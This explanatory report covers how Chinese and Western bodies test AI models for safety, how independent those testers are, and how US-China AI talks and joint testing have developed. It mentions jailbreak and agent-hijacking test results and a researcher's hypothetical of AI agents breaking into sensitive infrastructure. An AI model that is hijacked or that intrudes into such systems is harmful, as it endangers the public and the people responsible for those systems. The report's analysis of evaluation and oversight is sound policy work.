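Western readers miss some Chinese safety research. Ding, who reads Chinese and has followed CAICT's tests since 2024, admitted that he had missed the detailed work on coding models and so wrongly concluded that the tests' scope was shrinking. A critic who relies on English sources would be even more likely to overlook that work. Some Chinese researchers also feel that outsiders misjudge the country's rules. Concordia's newsletter recommended a November 2025 article whose headline reported that DeepSeek and Alibaba researchers had endorsed China's "misunderstood" regulatory framework.

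An unidentified commenter made a similar complaint under an online article about whether China is serious about AI safety. The commenter called the article misleading for treating a document from the AI Industry Alliance as a second round of commitments that companies had not signed. The commenter said the document was only a plan for future work, so nobody could have been expected to sign it yet.

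The commenter also pointed out that DeepSeek and other companies had already reported on the original commitments. The companies did sign in December 2024 and publish their accounts in July 2025. The comment linked to CAICT's page about the commitments but offered no other evidence about the second document. If that document was only a work plan, the missing signatures don't show that companies were unwilling to promise more. The missing signatures also don't show how well the companies kept their original commitments.

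Some of the evidence is unavailable even in Chinese. Readers of CAICT's report in Chinese can't find out which models scored worst. Alex Colville, an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, says Z.ai once kept a public list of software vulnerabilities that GLM-5.3 had found. The company later removed the list and said it would publish future findings through state databases. China's 2025 incident-reporting rules require companies to report serious cybersecurity incidents to the authorities but not to the public. Colville notes that American law doesn't generally require public disclosure either.

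Several Chinese experts think China demands too little of its AI developers. Zhang Linghan, a law professor who directs an AI governance institute in Beijing, says the rules for frontier AI don't require regular red-teaming and mainly depend on researchers behaving ethically and reporting problems to the government in time. Zhou Hui of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, a state research body, says the rules are fragmented and poorly enforced. He wants China to pass a comprehensive AI law and eventually give the central government the power to suspend extremely dangerous projects.

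Concordia says more broadly that companies' own safety assessments follow no common standard and lack independent verification, a criticism that also applies to Western developers. The grades for Chinese companies in the AI Safety Index are based on a similar complaint, and Zeng was on the panel that awarded the two most recent sets of grades.

### How independent are the evaluators?

A tester's independence matters most when outsiders can't repeat the test. A 2026 podcast from Tsinghua CISS, *Beyond Kimi K3*, discussed the value of third-party evaluation and a "worrying turn toward closed benchmarks", as its programme notes put it. CAISI's hacking requests are private and CAICT's results are anonymous, so readers have to trust both testers to some extent. Most of the organisations involved have government or commercial ties.

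| Evaluator | Main ties | Main reason for caution |
|---|---|---|
| CAICT | Industry ministry; works with the AI Industry Alliance | May protect the companies it tests |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | Government backing; develops AI models of its own | May avoid conclusions that embarrass the government |
| Concordia AI | Calls itself an independent social enterprise; has written frameworks with Shanghai AI Laboratory and Z.ai | Works with a company in the industry it monitors |
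| Zeng's institute | Shares researchers with the state-run Chinese Academy of Sciences | Depends on state institutions |
| CAISI | US Commerce Department | Has orders to examine Chinese models in particular |
| UK AISI | British government; works with AI developers | Needs companies' cooperation to test closed models before release |
| Future of Life Institute | Campaigns on AI risk | Chooses criteria that reflect its own priorities |
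| Cisco, Promptfoo and CrowdStrike | Sell security products | Benefit commercially from alarming results |

These ties affect how much support a result needs from elsewhere, though they don't make the measurements wrong. A finding is more convincing when it goes against the interests of the organisation that published it. CAICT's ministry wants the Chinese AI industry to succeed, so CAICT's poor ratings for 11 of 15 Chinese models are strong evidence of a real problem. For the same reason, CAISI's finding that GLM-5.2 resisted public hijacking attacks deserves more trust than another American report of a Chinese failure would.

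CAISI's jailbreak result for R1-0528 suited the American government politically, so confirmation from another source was especially useful. The best confirmation came from DeepSeek's own tests of R1. No comparable Chinese evidence supports CAISI's result on agent hijacking.

CAICT's arrangements also give companies some influence over what the public learns. For its 2026 tests, it invited companies to register their models and planned to issue certificates and publicise the results. A company that expects a bad result can choose not to register. The 2025 coding tests are more valuable in this respect because the models were open-source, so CAICT could have tested them without their developers' help.

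Western testing isn't fully open either. Britain's AI Security Institute wrote in *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* that it had evaluated more than 30 models but had shared its results mainly with governments and AI companies. In the winter 2025 index, the Future of Life Institute reported its reviewers' complaint that the outside testers used by both American and Chinese companies are not truly "independent".

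Chinese evaluators have the least freedom when the subject is political censorship. CAICT acknowledges that Chinese tests focus on whether models comply with the country's laws, policies and values, while foreign tests focus more on frontier risks and malicious use. A Chinese institute can publish a high jailbreak rate without challenging the Party, but it could hardly report that a model repeats misleading Party narratives. The lack of Chinese support for that finding is therefore not evidence against it.

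China also has no single institute equivalent to CAISI. The China AI Safety and Development Association presents itself as the counterpart to the Western institutes, but Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, found that it mainly represents China in international discussions and didn't appear to be set up to test frontier models independently. Its leaders credibly claimed to have government support, though the exact relationship was unclear. Organisations such as CAICT, Concordia and Shanghai AI Laboratory therefore do the testing, but their methods differ, which makes it hard to track one model across tests.

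## Have the disputes led to talks or joint testing?

The American and Chinese governments resumed talks about AI risks in 2026, but they have announced nothing that would settle whether a particular model is safe. The talks have not stopped the disputes. The US government published its distillation advisory about two weeks before the first round, and its ban on DeepSeek became public about four weeks after that round.

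### The September understanding

President Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed in Beijing in May 2026 that their governments should hold a dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported that the first round took place in September during trade negotiations in the US. Vice-Premier He Lifeng and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led it, according to udn.

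Xi then visited Washington, and each government published its own account of what the leaders had agreed. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a channel for "SI incidents", while China's State Council wrote "AI" in both places. The White House expected the next exchange "by" November, and China "in" November. Otherwise, both texts commit the governments to the same steps of exchanging views on risks and benefits, meeting again and setting up the channel. Neither text includes a promise to share test results or test a model together.

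The difference in names matters little, because Trump uses "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". The White House said the two leaders had agreed on his term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). China's Foreign Ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording", Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reported.

Bessent suggested later rounds could cover uncontrollable AI agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state actors, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. Three weeks later, MOFCOM gave a similar reason for its draft export controls, so the two governments share at least one concern about what Chinese companies publish.

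### What came of the Shenzhen meeting

On 10 November Bessent said he expected the two sides to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". Of the public statements about the talks, this one is the most relevant to the dispute over CAISI's results. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) makes clear that Bessent was describing what he hoped for from the dialogue, not something China had already agreed to.

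Trump and Xi met for an hour on 19 November at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Officials have since described the outcome in three ways:

- Trump said that he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that he gave no details of what these would be or when the two countries would negotiate them.
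- Bessent said the leaders had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. No written statement released after the meeting includes this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.
- China's Foreign Ministry wrote that both countries should prevent AI safety risks and keep the technology under human control. It mentioned no specific limits on military systems, as Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* points out.

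None of these descriptions mentions an exchange of testing methods. Trump's guardrails are also hard to reconcile with his summit speech, in which he opposed "any form of globalist regulation", according to VOA.

Separately from the leaders' meeting, the two governments had set a round of dialogue for 27 November and were preparing it through their trade negotiations, according to udn. Any exchange on testing would more likely come from the officials in that round than from the presidents' one-hour meeting.

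### Four kinds of engagement

"Cooperation" can mean several things, and they differ a great deal in how much they could help to settle a dispute about a model.

| Kind | Chinese participation | Latest evidence | Could it settle a dispute about a model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident notification | The government | Agreement in September 2026 to set up a channel | Only if someone reports a failure of that model |
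| Diplomatic talks | The government, with academics in unofficial talks | Next official round set for 27 November 2026 | Not without test results to discuss |
| Shared test methods | Academics contribute to international reports | Bessent's stated hope for an official exchange | Yes, if both sides test the same model |
| Access before release | Zhipu claimed to have used outside testers but did not name them | Its survey answers of July 2025 | Yes, and early enough to change the model |

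The September texts don't define which incidents the notification channel would cover. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, asks whether they would include a stolen model, an intrusion carried out with AI or a market crash, and who would answer on each side. If a stolen model counts, the two governments could use the channel to argue about distillation.

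The channel would be most useful in an emergency. The same article quotes the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who imagines AI agents getting into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure. Neither government has a clear way to assure the other that such an intrusion isn't a deliberate attack. But a high jailbreak rate isn't this kind of emergency, and CAISI has already published its figures.

Companies would also have to tell their governments what had happened. Lee and Hedlin argue in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* that AI companies in both countries don't provide the information the channel would need. No American federal law specifically requires companies to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities. China requires companies to report some incidents to the authorities, but the September understanding includes no promise to pass those reports on to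 Washington.

The CAC and China's industry and science ministries took part in an earlier round of AI talks as supporting agencies, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. The White House National Security Council and the State Department led the American side. Trade officials oversee the new dialogue, which may help it last longer because both governments want the trade talks to continue. But these officials would need help from people who test models to judge a disputed jailbreak result.

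Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* similarly argues that support from the two leaders produces "a channel rather than a process" unless agencies can evaluate models, define thresholds and act on what they find.

Chinese and American scholars also meet without their governments, in what diplomats call Track II talks. Tsinghua University has made a podcast episode about how much these meetings achieve. Participants can speak more freely than officials, but they can't make commitments for a ministry or company.

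### Could the two sides test models together?

Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* recommends starting with a few narrowly defined risks that both sides can treat as technical problems. Each country would share the tools and approaches it has developed. Limits on releasing models might follow once they trust each other more. Agent hijacking would be a better first subject than political censorship, on which the two governments want opposite answers.

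A shared testing method would remove some non-political disagreements. Even CAISI's own ExploitBench score for GLM-5.2 differed slightly from the score in its joint assessment with UK AISI, so an American and a Chinese institute would need to agree on settings, attacks and scoring before comparing results.

Talks or joint testing would also need suitable institutions. Lee and Hedlin report that CAISI has an annual budget of only $15 million, compared with almost $90 million for UK AISI. They add that the CAC has recently required safety tests and protection against loss of control, so Chinese regulators may have methods to share. But several Chinese agencies divide AI oversight among them, so an American institute would have no obvious single partner.

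China was not a founding member of the international network of AI safety institutes that nine countries and the European Union launched in November 2024. The American, British and Singaporean institutes ran the network's first joint test on an American model, Meta's Llama 3.1. Because China was absent, no Chinese institute had a say in how the network designed its first tests, though members can still test Chinese open-weight models.

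Beijing objects to such groupings in general. On 16 November 2026 a reporter asked spokesperson Mao Ning about an AI declaration the US had signed with nine other countries. She replied that countries should not form "closed and exclusive" circles, according to Jiemian's *外交部：各方应携手促进人工智能发展和治理* (2026). Her complaint would be fair if applied to a testing network that refused to let China join.

Chinese experts contribute to international scientific work. The International AI Safety Report of January 2025, which the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chaired, lists Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University among its senior advisers. The report reviews existing research and doesn't test models itself, so it can help experts agree on what the risks are but not on whether CAISI measured DeepSeek correctly.

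China also hosts its own meetings. Xi spoke at the opening of the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, and a high-level meeting on AI governance took place alongside it. According to the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Attends the High-Level Meeting* (2026), Xi called on countries to put people first, develop AI for good and build a fair system of global governance. Almost any government could endorse these aims. UK AISI and CAISI published their assessment of Kimi K3 five days after the governance meeting, and a Chinese institute could have responded to it much more concretely.

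### Access before release

Outside testing is most useful before a company releases open weights, because nobody can withdraw them afterwards. CAISI and UK AISI published all their assessments of DeepSeek, Z.ai and Moonshot models after the models had launched.

Kimi K3 is the least clear case. The institutes published their results a week after Moonshot launched K3 but four days before it released the weights, so they can't have downloaded the weights, as CAISI did with DeepSeek's models. They may have used the same online service as any customer, so the timing is not good evidence that Moonshot gave them special access, though it doesn't rule that out.

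Private arrangements could also exist. Zhipu's unnamed testers, for example, could in principle have included a Western institute. But readers cannot check this, and a private test does little to convince a sceptical customer.

Chinese companies have good reasons to hesitate over joint testing. Washington has threatened Moonshot with sanctions, and sending unreleased weights to an American institute might well count as an export that a company must now register in advance. The draft export controls exempt access through an online interface, so a company could probably let CAISI test a model that way without a licence. CAISI could then measure refusals and resistance to hijacking, but could not test what happens when someone retrains the model.

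Giving testers access is voluntary for many Western companies too, and Anthropic reportedly declined to give UK AISI its latest model before release. If the US and Chinese governments required this access from every developer, Chinese companies could not complain that the US had singled them out. The legal scholar Gilad Abiri made a similar proposal in the Chinese business publication Caixin, arguing in *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) that the dialogue should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system.

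### Two readings of the talks

On the more hopeful reading, the two governments cooperate more than their public statements suggest. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, contrasted the September talks with Trump's public rejection of guardrails. China also kept talking while rejecting American accusations. MOFCOM called the distillation advisory baseless on 9 September, and by 24 September it was announcing the first AI dialogue. Preparations for the next round continued despite the DeepSeek ban.

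After the May summit, Fudan University (2026) called the long-term prospects for cooperation on AI "promising". Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, draw hope from the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which the US and Chinese armed forces discuss safety at sea. They argue that such talks can last if the meetings are regular, the subject is narrow and both sides get something useful from them.

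The evidence so far better supports the more sceptical reading, that the talks have done nothing to resolve the disputed findings. The day after the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent, who leads the American side of the dialogue, said that American companies must keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, which he said attackers were using, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. China has not publicly offered to use the talks to examine any fault that CAISI reported.

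The hopeful view may still prove right about relations between the governments. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted in The Straits Times, thinks an arms control treaty for AI is very unlikely in the foreseeable future. But an American and a Chinese institute could check a jailbreak rate without a treaty by downloading the same model, running the same attacks and publishing both sets of results.
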